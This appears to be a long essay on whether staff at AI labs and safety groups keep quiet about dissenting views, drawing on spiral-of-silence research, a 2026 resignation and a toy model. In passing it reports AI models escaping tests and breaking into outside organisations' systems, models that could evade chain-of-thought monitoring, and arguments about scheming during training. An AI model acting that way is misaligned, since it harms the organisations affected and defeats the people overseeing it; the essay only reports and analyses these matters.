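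By early 2017, the leaders of both organisations expected human-level AI sooner than they had before. According to Taylor, people made "quite a lot of effort" to convince her that they were right, and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI even in the abstract. Someone in the wider community told her that if she doubted the short forecasts, she must think she was better at judging such things than Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Taylor adds that Yudkowsky himself would reject that way of arguing. When she considered publishing her own estimate of when AI would arrive, others discouraged her, saying that a real conversation on the subject would make AI come sooner, which would be more dangerous.

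MIRI had also become very secretive. It told researchers not even to ask one another what they were working on, because the question might force someone with a secret project to reveal that it existed. Such a rule would have made it harder for a doubter to find out whether colleagues had good technical grounds for their forecasts, were deferring to the leaders, or had private doubts too.

Taylor published little about these experiences for years, "to a large degree because I've been afraid". She wrote about them after Zoe Curzi, a former member of another group, Leverage Research, published a critical account of that group and received a generally good response. This fits the theory closely, since Taylor had expected a hostile response until she saw a similar account received well, and then she spoke.

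Nate Soares, who led MIRI for most of Taylor's time there, replied publicly to her account. He thought she was truthfully reporting her experience as she remembered it, but felt she had misconstrued some of their conversations. His main example was a plan for using advanced AI, which he had mentioned as his best concrete idea at the time and Taylor had understood as something that had to be done. He didn't dispute in his reply that people had discouraged her from publishing a forecast. He also worried that replying might make others think they couldn't criticise a former employer without the employer arguing back. Taylor thanked him and linked to his reply from her post.

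Other readers were more divided. A former employee of both organisations pointed out that many of their staff had joined the discussion and were trying to work out what had happened, which a group intent on hiding things would not do. One commenter thought that a circle of outside critics had shaped Taylor's view of MIRI. Taylor was also writing four years after the events, about a period that ended in a severe mental health crisis, and she says that her worst fears of retaliation at the time came from an error in her thinking. None of this gives much reason to doubt the narrower claim about the forecast. But hers is one person's account of one small organisation, and we can't tell from it how many of her colleagues had the same doubts.

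The reason people gave Taylor for not publishing would have applied to the other side too. A researcher who expected human-level AI soon because two techniques looked likely to combine well had an even stronger reason to stay quiet, since publishing the idea might help someone build it. Readers raised this point about her earlier essay, *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019), in which she argued that social and financial pressures were pushing people towards short forecasts whatever the evidence. One reply made a comparison with biological weapons. If someone publishes an essay claiming that such weapons are very hard to make, a person who knows an easy method won't post a correction. The public debate then tilts towards reassurance because the people who are alarmed stay quiet.

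Readers also objected that the word "scam" in the 2019 essay blurred the difference between lying and honest bias. One thought Taylor could have written an equally persuasive essay about pressure towards long forecasts, which she denied. Another said that long forecasts were the respectable position among AI researchers in general, who associated short ones with hype and feared that their field would lose funding when the hype collapsed. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Taylor's experience is evidence about the social circle around MIRI, not about the whole field. A researcher in 2019 might have felt foolish at an academic conference for predicting human-level AI within ten years, and at a MIRI party for predicting it in fifty.

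AI has advanced much faster since then than the doubters expected. Six years after the essay appeared, one commenter returned to the thread to say they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and that its boosters had been basically right in 2019 to call it underrated. This doesn't count against Taylor's account of the pressure, because a group can discourage an opinion that turns out to be wrong. But fewer people at any lab probably now hold the view she felt unable to publish.

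Anthropic may have allowed disagreement about AI timelines. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Roose in 2023 that "some of us" expected AI as capable as a college-educated person in perhaps five to ten years. He would more likely have said "we" if he had been describing a party line.

### Doubts about the danger itself

Nobody in Roose's report says that catastrophic risk is negligible, but Kaplan said that many Anthropic recruits arrived believing that AI was important while being "really skeptical of any of these long-term concerns". They became concerned, he said, when they saw how quickly the systems were improving. He was explaining why the gloom at the company wasn't intentional.

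Kaplan may well have been right, since the systems were improving quickly and the people who worked on them saw it first. But a chief scientist would have much the same impression if some of the sceptics had stopped telling him their doubts. When senior people like to describe how doubters came round, the remaining doubters learn what is expected of them. Kaplan gave no numbers and mentioned nobody who had stayed sceptical. Readers can't tell from an interview which recruits changed their minds and which, if any, just stopped voicing their doubts.

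LessWrong, an online forum where much of the AI safety community writes, provides more evidence of how people worried about AI risk treat criticism of their arguments. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) attacked the case for existential risk, or "x-risk", in unusually blunt terms. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher by then at Google DeepMind, had spent thousands of hours proving theorems about AI systems that seek power, and had come to think that a confused idea about how AI training works had misdirected that effort.

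The main target was an argument about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. According to this counting argument, a system that behaves well because it has the intended goals needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer could have almost any goal, since nearly all of them would give it a reason to behave well during training. There are therefore many more possible schemers than systems with the intended goals, so training is more likely to produce a schemer.

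Turner quoted a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who applied the same reasoning to a neural network trained to add four-digit numbers from a limited set of examples. An astronomical number of mathematical functions fit those examples perfectly, and nearly all of them give wrong answers to every other sum. If counting were a good guide, the network would fail on sums it hasn't seen, but in practice such networks learn to add. Turner concluded that we can learn almost nothing about what training will produce by counting possibilities, and that the argument is no evidence that the methods then in use would create schemers.

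Turner's position differs greatly from the dismissive view. Turner said explicitly that the essay was not an argument that alignment is easy, and it listed dangers that Turner still feared, including people having AI systems carry out large projects autonomously, misuse by governments, and power collecting in automated systems that nobody understands. The argument also excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act independently. Labs have since moved considerably toward building such systems, so the argument applies to a smaller share of AI now than in 2024.

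Forum members discussed *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* openly, and it went out as a narrated episode in a feed called LessWrong (Curated & Popular). One commenter agreed with its central point and called it the best statement of that point they had seen on the site. Another agreed that scheming was unlikely but put the chance nearer to 5% than to 0.1%, which they didn't find very reassuring. When asked about systems that learn through very long periods of trial and error in realistic settings, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea. In an earlier exchange, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had conceded that counting functions is invalid but said that his own arguments had always counted something else, which Turner didn't believe.

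A later reviewer called the post deeply confused and argued that counting is a reasonable way to express ignorance when we don't know how a method works. Researchers spent decades selecting methods that cope well with new examples, so it is no surprise that today's networks can add, but nobody has selected methods in the same way for producing networks with good goals. The replies described here were sometimes sharp, but they addressed whether Turner was right, and none treated the doubt as something a serious person shouldn't express.

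Turner nevertheless thought criticizing the community was socially risky. When LessWrong's moderators asked for feedback in *How do you feel about LessWrong these days* (2023), someone who appears to be Turner complained of "a lot of groupthink", though less than a year or two before, and predicted that posting the complaint "might burn social capital". Turner also recalled persuading people of each step in an argument, only for them to reject its unpopular conclusion. If this account is accurate, prevailing opinion was affecting what people believed as well as what they said.

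The same thread contains a rarer kind of comment, in which a long-standing contributor described their own silence. They used to post their strangest ideas on the site at once, but had stopped because they expected the response to depress them. They wondered how many other unconventional writers felt the same. They also disliked much of the writing on alignment, which they considered unfalsifiable, but they didn't say that the ideas they were holding back were about AI. Another user named Turner as someone they valued for speaking up against groupthink, so dissent evidently brought some admiration along with any drawbacks.

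Turner's case shows that a well-known researcher could attack a central argument for AI risk and keep an audience. It can't show whether less established people kept quiet, because those who decided against writing such an essay left no public record of it. Taylor's account is more useful here because she had kept quiet and later said so. A few more accounts like hers, from people who had worked at Anthropic and thought its fears exaggerated, would support this view better than many confident public critics.

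Some safety organisations also publish criticism of their own case. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI and its risks, points out that "goal-directed" can mean several things. Companies may want AI systems that pursue goals in some useful sense, and such systems could do so without having the sort of goals that would drive them to control everything. A junior researcher could raise this at a safety-branded lab and probably sound thoughtful, because finding a weak step in the argument shows that they take it seriously.

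Taylor took a pay cut to work on alignment, and Turner published a list of remaining fears along with the criticism. Both had accepted that AI could be catastrophic, so the way others treated them is a poor guide to how Anthropic's staff would treat a colleague who called the whole argument nonsense, as Yann LeCun more or less did in public while at Meta.

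## The view that each company silences a different concern

On a third view of silence at AI companies, "safety concern" is too broad a category. Employees at each company can talk freely about some dangers, but face consequences for raising those that undercut the company's reason for doing what it does. For example, "AI could kill everyone" and "we should stop building it" are both safety concerns, but people at an AI company may react to them very differently. An Anthropic employee who says that AI could kill everyone is repeating the reason the company exists, while one who says "we should stop building it" is telling colleagues to give up their current work.

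### What each company needs to be true

Amodei's "race to the top" argument depends on four beliefs: very powerful AI is coming soon and could be disastrous, less careful developers will build it if careful ones hold back, Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, and Anthropic has more influence at the frontier than it would elsewhere. A colleague who predicts extinction supports the first belief, while one who thinks the rivals are no worse, or that Anthropic should stop, disputes one of the others.

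By the same reasoning, different concerns go unspoken at a company whose staff mainly want to get useful products to many people. Engineers there can openly raise worries about a chatbot that encourages self-harm or helps with fraud, since fixing such faults improves the product. Their colleagues would be less receptive to someone who thinks the next model shouldn't exist.

This view can explain most of the evidence for the other two, which is both an attraction and a weakness. After the fact, an outsider can nearly always find some belief that an unspoken concern would have threatened. The view therefore deserves credit only where it implies in advance which concerns will be hard to voice. At Anthropic, it implies that employees should find it easier to say that AI may kill everyone than to say that Anthropic should stop, or that it isn't the responsible company it believes it is. In September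 2026, one resignation presented the staff with all these ideas at once.

### Jacob Coxon's seven posts

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in the first of seven posts. That post had 169 million views by 13 September (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

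CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes much of the thread. Coxon expected that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power. He wrote that the people building them sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. By his account, many at OpenAI carry on because they "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly.

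Coxon called this a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the chat system where staff talk. He thought preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He ended by asking other researchers whether they should get on with their work or call for different conditions.

His contrast fits the third view closely. In his account, many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the danger, while people at Anthropic had grasped it and concluded that they must be the ones to build the dangerous thing.

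Coxon's comparison is useful because he did the same kind of work at both companies, but he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had spent only four months at Anthropic and left two months before any of his shares vested. He had moved there partly because of its reputation for safety, as CTech reports, so he probably arrived expecting the difference he later described. Most of what he saw at OpenAI also came before an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident frightened many researchers, so his account of his old colleagues may have been out of date by the time he published it.

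He was also less critical of Anthropic than his first post suggests. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise on safety, though he feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) relays a WIRED interview in which Coxon called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. He objected to trusting any company with the job.

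### What Anthropic's staff agreed with

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

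Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote his own thread in a personal capacity. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that Marks said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Lichtenberg reports that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

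Current Anthropic employees were able to say publicly, under their own names, that AI may kill everyone and that the company did not know how to prevent it. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, calls Hubinger's reply a move that no public relations team would have approved. No reprisal against Hubinger, Marks or Benton has come to light. According to paddo, Dario Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Such agreement from the chief executive would make it hard for a manager to punish an engineer for voicing the same fear.

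Coxon's thread suggests that this fear had been easy to express inside the company for some time. He had heard executives voice it in private, while the press got a milder version. Mowshowitz described the replies as a preference cascade, in which people reveal a view they had hidden once they see others do so. If Coxon was right, they had hidden it from the public much more than from one another.

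Anthropic was also willing to publish unflattering findings about its own models, so criticism of them is evidently normal work there. The day after Coxon resigned, it released an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests that were mistakenly open to the internet. Hall writes that in July Anthropic had treated the three incidents it then knew about more as operational failures than as alignment failures. In the new assessment, it found that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had played a part. Anthropic also conceded, Gonzales reports, that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude had believed at the time.

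The replies to Coxon were more selective than the headlines implied. Hubinger replied to the post about what AI developers believe, so his word "here" may refer only to that post. He also said Anthropic was trying its best, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that it was acting irresponsibly. Anna Wang, a member of Anthropic's technical staff who used to work at Google DeepMind, came closer to endorsing that charge. She quoted the post that contained it and called it "a common sentiment amongst my peers". But she then wrote about the lack of a scientific plan for AI that improves itself, so it is unclear how much of the post she meant.

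No Anthropic employee seems to have contradicted Coxon or Hubinger in public, but people outside the company who disagreed with them were easy to find. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that plenty of serious researchers put the risk far lower than Hubinger did, some at effectively zero. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practices might be a more attainable first step.

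Anyone at Anthropic who thought Hubinger's 10% was much too high would have had to correct the head of alignment science under a post with 40 million views. The episode therefore fits the quiet doubters described in the previous section at least as well as it fits a staff who all agreed.

### "We should stop"

None of the replies from Hubinger, Marks, Benton or Wang that appeared in the press called for Anthropic to stop or supported Coxon's temporary ban. The third view predicts this, but the four would also have written such replies if they thought stopping was a bad idea, in which case they weren't keeping quiet about anything.

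Engineers who wanted a slowdown, however, could quote their chief executive from 12 September onward. On that day, Amodei (2026) wrote in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

The essay proposed much less than Coxon wanted. paddo points out that Amodei said pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and reads his agreement with Coxon as a way of staying in control. Amodei's own reason is that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. On either reading, a slowdown could now fit the company's plan but a halt still could not.

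The researchers who told Wright they wanted a halt spoke anonymously, which fits the third view. But those who were sure people could control AI also spoke anonymously, so the anonymity is weak evidence about whether either opinion is silenced.

### "We are not the responsible ones"

An Anthropic employee who doubted that the company was much safer than its rivals could have cited the Future of Life Institute's safety grades from the summer of 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic the best overall grade of any developer it assessed. Gonzales reports that this was a C+, against a C for OpenAI, and that both got a D+ for existential safety. Someone could fairly ask whether so small a lead justifies joining a race that may kill everyone.

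Coxon and Mrinank Sharma are the Anthropic employees best known for saying that the company falls short of its own standards, and both said it as they left. If making this criticism has bad consequences for current employees, we would expect to hear it mostly from people who are leaving, but people who believe it also have less reason to stay.

Marks is a partial exception, because he still worked at Anthropic when he named commercial pressure as one reason companies keep building AI, a less flattering motive than the one in Anthropic's official account of itself. But he was writing about AI developers in general, so readers could decide how far the point applied to his employer.

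Outsiders have long complained that Anthropic's safety researchers warn about AI in general but rarely challenge their own leaders. The replies to Coxon did not satisfy these critics. Zeteo asked why the staff had taken so long to speak, and whether planning for alignment was not Hubinger's own job. It also printed a reply to someone on X from Drake Thomas, another member of Anthropic's technical staff. Thomas wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he expected a great many colleagues would too. He insisted that the staff were scared and that this was not marketing.

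Thomas's reply is a good answer to the charge of greed but a weaker one to the charge of deference, because a person who doesn't care about money may still trust Amodei's judgement too readily. Someone who has given up other work to prevent a catastrophe may find it especially hard to conclude that their employer is making one more likely. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan is better evidence of independence, but he was describing an unsolved scientific problem and did not say that anyone in charge had made a mistake. Staff may often object to particular decisions on internal channels that outsiders can't see.

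### China as a rival

Coxon also raised a concern that got far less attention than extinction. He told Axios that it sometimes felt as if there was "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. The remark bears on the second link in Anthropic's chain of beliefs. If the rivals are less of a threat than people at the company think, the case for racing them is weaker.

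Another researcher had left partly over the same subject a year earlier. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from using its services, and grouped China with "adversarial" nations. Yao Shunyu, a physicist by training who had studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was then working on Claude. (A different researcher with the same name worked at OpenAI.) He soon moved to Google DeepMind, and wrote on his personal website that roughly 40% of his reason for leaving was disagreement with Anthropic's statements about China, and that most of the rest involved internal matters he could not discuss.

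Yao also wrote that he believed most people at Anthropic would disagree with the statement, but that he saw no way to stay. If he was right about his colleagues, this is a better example of the third view than anything in Coxon's thread. Many people at the company talk about human extinction, but in that case most of its employees objected to its position on China and said little about it in public.

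Yao's account calls for caution because he was guessing at other people's opinions, and colleagues may have been more sympathetic when speaking to him than they were otherwise. He did not report that anyone had punished him for objecting. A person can also find it intolerable to work for a company that calls their country an adversary, even if everyone there listens kindly. Yao and Coxon both doubted how the rival was portrayed, and both said so publicly only after leaving.

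### OpenAI before and after the summer of 2026

Calvin French-Owen, a co-founder of the software company Segment, spent about a year at OpenAI and helped launch its coding agent, Codex. His essay *Reflections on OpenAI*, published in July 2025 after he left on good terms, describes daily life there more fully than most former employees have. He wrote that safety got more attention than readers of OpenAI's critics might guess, and that many people worked on it. Most of the safety work he saw concerned practical risks, including hate speech, political manipulation, self-harm, help with biological weapons, and hidden instructions that hijack a model. He saw less focus on an intelligence explosion or on AI systems that seek power, though he knew that some colleagues worked on those.

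This agrees well with Coxon's remark that many at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, though the two worked on different things there. But French-Owen was describing what people concentrated on, and he didn't say that anyone got into trouble for bringing up an intelligence explosion. A subject can go unmentioned because few people find it interesting, or because they are busy shipping a product. Jan Leike's departure in 2024 is better evidence that speaking up could have consequences, since he had argued with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities before he left.

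By September 2026, one of those leaders was making a similar argument. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki (2026) expected that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He was also losing confidence in OpenAI's main method of checking its models, in which researchers read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) for signs of bad intentions. This method becomes less informative as models get better at manipulating their own reasoning and at thinking without writing anything down.

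He concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He wrote that racing ahead regardless of the consequences seems absurd "once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". That week, Coxon said in almost the same words that many at OpenAI had failed to internalize those stakes. Both statements can be true, since a chief scientist can be more worried than most of the staff.

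Pachocki's rank may have protected him, but some lower-ranking staff spoke up too. Zeteo reports that Jason Wolfe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, responded to Hubinger's post by calling the pace of development "frankly terrifying". paddo mentions two OpenAI safety staff who said, in a personal capacity, that the labs should slow down. However risky it was to say this at OpenAI in 2024, it was less risky by the autumn of 2026.

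Pachocki's essay also suggests where the boundary may now lie. He wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier, though he doubted that the research community as a whole should speed up. That is close to Anthropic's reasoning, and it makes similar things awkward for an OpenAI employee to say. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI announced the same day that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher had reached a record in August, and that several teams had stopped holding office hours because AI agents now answered most questions. A researcher who shared all of Pachocki's fears and asked OpenAI to stop automating research would test the company's tolerance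 much more than he did.

Lobbying would be another test of this view. Pachocki wanted outside auditors, among others, to enforce safety standards. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, said on X that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states, including Massachusetts. No current OpenAI employee is known to have publicly mentioned the two together.

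### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The evidence about the other large developers is patchier, and more of it comes from leaders than from staff. At Google DeepMind, fear of extinction seems to have been common among safety researchers. Alex Turner, who left in June 2026, wrote after Coxon's resignation that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, and that it had been "literally my day job" to think about how to prevent it. Wang's remark about her peers may also cover her time there. Because the company paid people to study the danger, the subject was unlikely to be taboo, at least within that team. Talking to the public may have been harder. Lichtenberg recalls that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

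Military work has caused more open conflict. In May 2024 nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed an internal letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. TIME revealed the letter that August and reported that the signatories had received no meaningful response. A month before the letter, Google had dismissed about 50 staff after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google said it had dismissed them for disrupting its offices, and most were not AI researchers. Even so, someone at DeepMind might reasonably have concluded that discussing Google's customers was riskier than discussing human extinction from AI.

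Meta under Yann LeCun looked like the opposite of Anthropic. In October 2024 LeCun told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI as a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." Meta also let anyone download its models, a policy that would be much harder to defend if such models might become catastrophic. A researcher who voiced that worry would have contradicted both the chief scientist and the company's strategy, but no former employee seems to have described keeping quiet about it. The best-known complaint from inside Meta's AI division was about a culture of fear, which Tijmen Blankevoort, a researcher who left in 2025, blamed on constant performance reviews and layoffs.

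The views expressed by Meta's leaders then changed quickly. In mid-2025 Meta made Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer, a few months after he had co-written a paper that compared superintelligence with nuclear weapons as a threat to national security. That July, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Nolan reports that by the summer of 2026 senior Meta researchers were among those who had signed a staff letter asking for tools to slow AI development. Some of them may have held that opinion all along, and some had probably not worked at Meta in LeCun's time.

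Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, has repeatedly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 20%, so an employee can safely say the same. Musk also objects strongly to what he regards as censorship by other developers, which makes everyday safeguards a more delicate subject than extinction. Former employees told The Verge in early 2026 that safety work at xAI had nearly stopped, and one said Musk wanted its chatbot, Grok, to be more "unhinged". They were describing Musk's priorities, and their account doesn't establish what happened to colleagues who objected.

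A clearer case of a penalty at xAI involved a product comparison rather than catastrophic risk. In February 2025, Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer, posted a personal ranking of AI models for coding that placed the unreleased Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's models. He said the company told him to delete the post or lose his job, and he resigned. xAI may have been protecting confidential information. But its staff will have noticed that an engineer could not publicly rank Grok below a competitor, even though their chief executive could speak publicly about the end of humanity.

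The table applies the third view to each company. No lab has published a survey of what its employees think their colleagues believe, so every entry in the second column is an inference. In the other columns, "inferred" marks entries based on a company's strategy or its leaders' statements, without direct testimony from staff.

| Company | Perceived majority view (all inferred) | Easier to raise | Costlier to raise | Main evidence |
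|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could be catastrophic, so careful people should build it first | Extinction, misbehaving models, the lack of a plan; a slower pace since September 2026 | Halting (inferred); doubts about Anthropic's special role (inferred); doubts about its line on China | Coxon's posts, the replies by Hubinger and Marks, Yao's account |
| OpenAI | Until mid-2026, practical harms matter most; since then, opinion is shifting | Misuse and harm to users; a slower pace since September 2026 | Extinction and the company's priorities, in 2024; ending work on automated research, now (inferred) | French-Owen's essay, Coxon's posts, Leike's exit, Pachocki |
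| Google DeepMind | AI is risky, but its benefits to science justify building it | Extinction, at least among safety researchers | Military and government contracts | Posts by Turner and Wang, the 2024 staff letter, the dismissals at Google |
| Meta | Under LeCun, extinction is a silly worry; since then, unclear | Everyday harms (inferred); a slower pace by mid-2026 | Extinction, under LeCun (inferred) | Statements by LeCun and Zuckerberg, Meta signatures on the 2026 letter |
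| xAI | AI may be dangerous, and so is censoring it | Extinction (inferred) | Stronger safeguards on Grok (inferred); unflattering comparisons with rivals | Musk's statements, former staff quoted in The Verge, De Kraker's resignation |

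## Can a small outspoken group silence a majority?

Much of the public evidence about opinion inside AI companies comes from a few dozen people who speak under their own names, and their colleagues listen to them too. If some of these people would say the same things however unpopular they were, the rest of the staff could mistake a minority view for the majority view and fall silent. Mathematical models show several ways this could happen, but there is much less evidence that it happens among real people.

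### The hard core and the avant-garde

Two minorities in Noelle-Neumann's surveys were talkative, and in 1974 she suggested this was because a long struggle can reduce a losing side to its hard core. Critics objected that some people never fall silent, and she later described the avant-garde as a second group who resist the pressure to do so. The hard core have already lost and are, in her words as quoted by Griffin, "relegated to a completely defensive position in public". Her example was Don Quixote, who stays loyal to a code of chivalry that died two centuries earlier, although people laugh at him and he keeps losing. The avant-garde are reformers, artists and intellectuals who believe they are ahead of their time. They are isolated too, but they want the public to respond, even with hostility, and they can bear the isolation because they expect everyone else to catch up.

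A hard core can survive a spiral of silence, but starting one takes more. Noelle-Neumann wrote that only people who are not threatened by isolation can set off the process by which public opinion forms, a description that fits both the hard core and the avant-garde. She also thought that a minority would probably win if it was sure of its future and the majority doubted its own. Of the two groups, only the avant-garde have that confidence. Her two talkative minorities faced majorities of 53% to 61%, and nothing in her figures suggests that those majorities had gone quiet.

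Someone can move from one group to the other without changing their mind. An OpenAI employee who argued for slower development in the summer of 2024, just after the company disbanded its Superalignment team, looked like a holdout from a faction that had lost. By September 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist was making a similar argument, the same employee looked like an early supporter of it. Colleagues who saw the employee that way would be more likely to expect the view to spread, and under Noelle-Neumann's theory that expectation could silence people who disagreed.

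Some critics think both groups are an afterthought. Griffin reports that the French social psychologist Serge Moscovici called them a "finagle factor" that rescues the theory whenever opinion moves against its predictions. Moscovici spent his career studying how a minority that stands firm can change a majority's mind. J. David Kennamer, quoted in McGraw Hill's *Spiral of Silence Theory*, found it hard to imagine either side of the abortion debate giving up because it felt outnumbered. Moscovici's point matters for interpreting silence at a lab, because if a few worried engineers persuade their colleagues, outsiders will hear less optimism, just as they would if the engineers had intimidated those colleagues. Only a private survey could show whether the colleagues had been persuaded or intimidated.

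### Certainty, temperament and persistence

Matthes, Rios Morrison and Schemer (2010), in *A Spiral of Silence for Some*, proposed that the hard core are the people most certain of their opinions. They tested this idea with data from three surveys and wrote that nobody had tested it directly before. The climate of opinion predicted whether people with low or moderate certainty would express their views, but not whether the very certain would.

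This is weaker than saying that people who are certain of their views always speak. Someone can be sure of a view and keep it private among both friendly and hostile people. Being certain of a view also differs from holding an extreme one. A researcher may be very confident that the chance of catastrophe is about 5%, while a colleague who leans towards 50% changes their mind every month. If Matthes and colleagues are right, the colleague with the more alarming estimate is the one whose willingness to speak depends on who is around them.

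Later tests have given less support to the idea that certainty makes people more willing to speak. Snurb (2022), a blog report from a communication conference, describes an online experiment on COVID-19 measures presented by Jule Scheper. People were more willing to speak when they felt they were in the majority and saw the subject as a moral one, but their certainty had no effect. In *Speaking up or Silencing out in the Face of Rising Right-Wing Populism*, Thurre, Gale and Staerklé (2019) used surveys of 195,194 people in 15 European countries and included hard-core status as a control. They were surprised to find that hard-core individuals were not consistently more outspoken than others, and that the pattern varied by country and issue.

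Temperament may matter more. In *Experimentální ověření teorie spirály mlčení v online a offline prostředí*, Kalvas and Přibylová (2017) ran two laboratory experiments in which 85 Czech students discussed four controversial subjects on an anonymous blog and face to face. The researchers recorded who spoke. Students spoke less readily in the minority than in the majority only if they had a stronger fear of isolation.

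If one employee in ten doesn't mind being unpopular, whatever their views, then on a staff of 60 optimists and 40 worried people, about six optimists and four worried people will be like this, and the larger side keeps its advantage. A minority can outtalk a majority much more easily if persistence comes with the opinion. That is plausible for people who think everyone may die, and rather less so for people who think things will probably be fine. But someone who considers the field of AI safety a waste of money might be just as persistent.

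Thurre, Gale and Staerklé also provide some of the best evidence on whether a minority can quiet a majority outside a laboratory. They counted people as outspoken if, in the past year, they had signed a petition, displayed a campaign badge or sticker, or joined a lawful demonstration. Between 2002 and 2016, strong opponents of immigration in Ireland, 16.8% of the sample, became more outspoken, but other Irish respondents did not become significantly quieter. In France, the majority favoured immigration and grew less outspoken, although opponents stayed about as outspoken as before. The surveys did not ask what people thought others believed, or what the petitions were about, so Thurre and colleagues could not establish what had quieted the French majority.

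### A hundred employees

An invented company shows how much a hard core could matter if people responded strongly to what they heard. Of its 100 employees, 60 are optimists and 40 are worried. Hard-core employees speak in every round. In the first round, nobody knows what anyone else thinks, and three in ten ordinary employees speak. In each later round, ordinary employees on each side all speak if their side supplied at least half of the views voiced in the previous round, and otherwise they all keep quiet.

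| Who always speaks | Round one, optimists to worried | Round two onward, optimists to worried |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 to 12 | 60 to 0 |
| 20 of the worried | 18 to 26 | 0 to 40 |
| 20 of the worried and 20 optimists | 32 to 26 | 60 to 20 |

Without a hard core of people who always speak, the larger side wins and the worried employees fall silent. When 20 worried employees always speak, six of the other 20 join them in round one, making 26 voices against 18. All 60 optimists then conclude that they are outnumbered and stop talking. If 20 optimists also always speak, 12 of the other 40 join them at first, giving the optimists a lead of 32 to 26. Eventually, only the 20 worried employees who always speak are still voicing their concern.

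The worried don't need 20 stubborn people if ordinary employees speak three times in ten. Nine are enough to put them ahead in the first round, since nine plus three-tenths of the other 31 is just over 18, the number of optimists expected to speak. If ordinary employees speak only one time in ten, three stubborn people are enough, but if they speak half the time, it takes 21. A small group therefore has its best chance when most people say little, as is probably the case on a subject that most engineers find awkward or tiring. At the three-in-ten rate, 12 stubborn optimists would be enough to resist the 20 stubborn worriers.

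The dramatic result depends mostly on the rule that everyone on the losing side falls silent at once. The pooled research in the first section found a much weaker response. If the 20 stubborn worriers keep talking and the 80 ordinary employees respond to round one only as strongly as the average correlation of .10 implies, colleagues hear from about 31 worried people and 27 optimistic ones. At the stronger correlation of .34, they hear from about 33 and 20. In both cases the minority sounds like a majority, which could badly mislead a visitor or a new recruit, but many optimists are still talking.

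The example also assumes that everyone hears everyone, that nobody changes their mind, and that listeners give each voice equal weight. Colleagues may discount someone who makes the same speech every week. They may also remember the speech better than the mild remarks of four other people, or see it repeated in a company chat channel and forget that it always came from the same person. The conclusion also depends on the first round, when nobody knows what the majority thinks. At a company with a strong reputation, new employees arrive with a guess about the majority view.

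Griffin notes that participants in Asch's line experiments could withstand the group when just one other person shared their judgement. This suggests that a single optimist who speaks first might make it easier for several others to speak, even while worried employees are still heard far more. The example leaves out this effect because its employees care only about which side is ahead.

### When the minority is better connected

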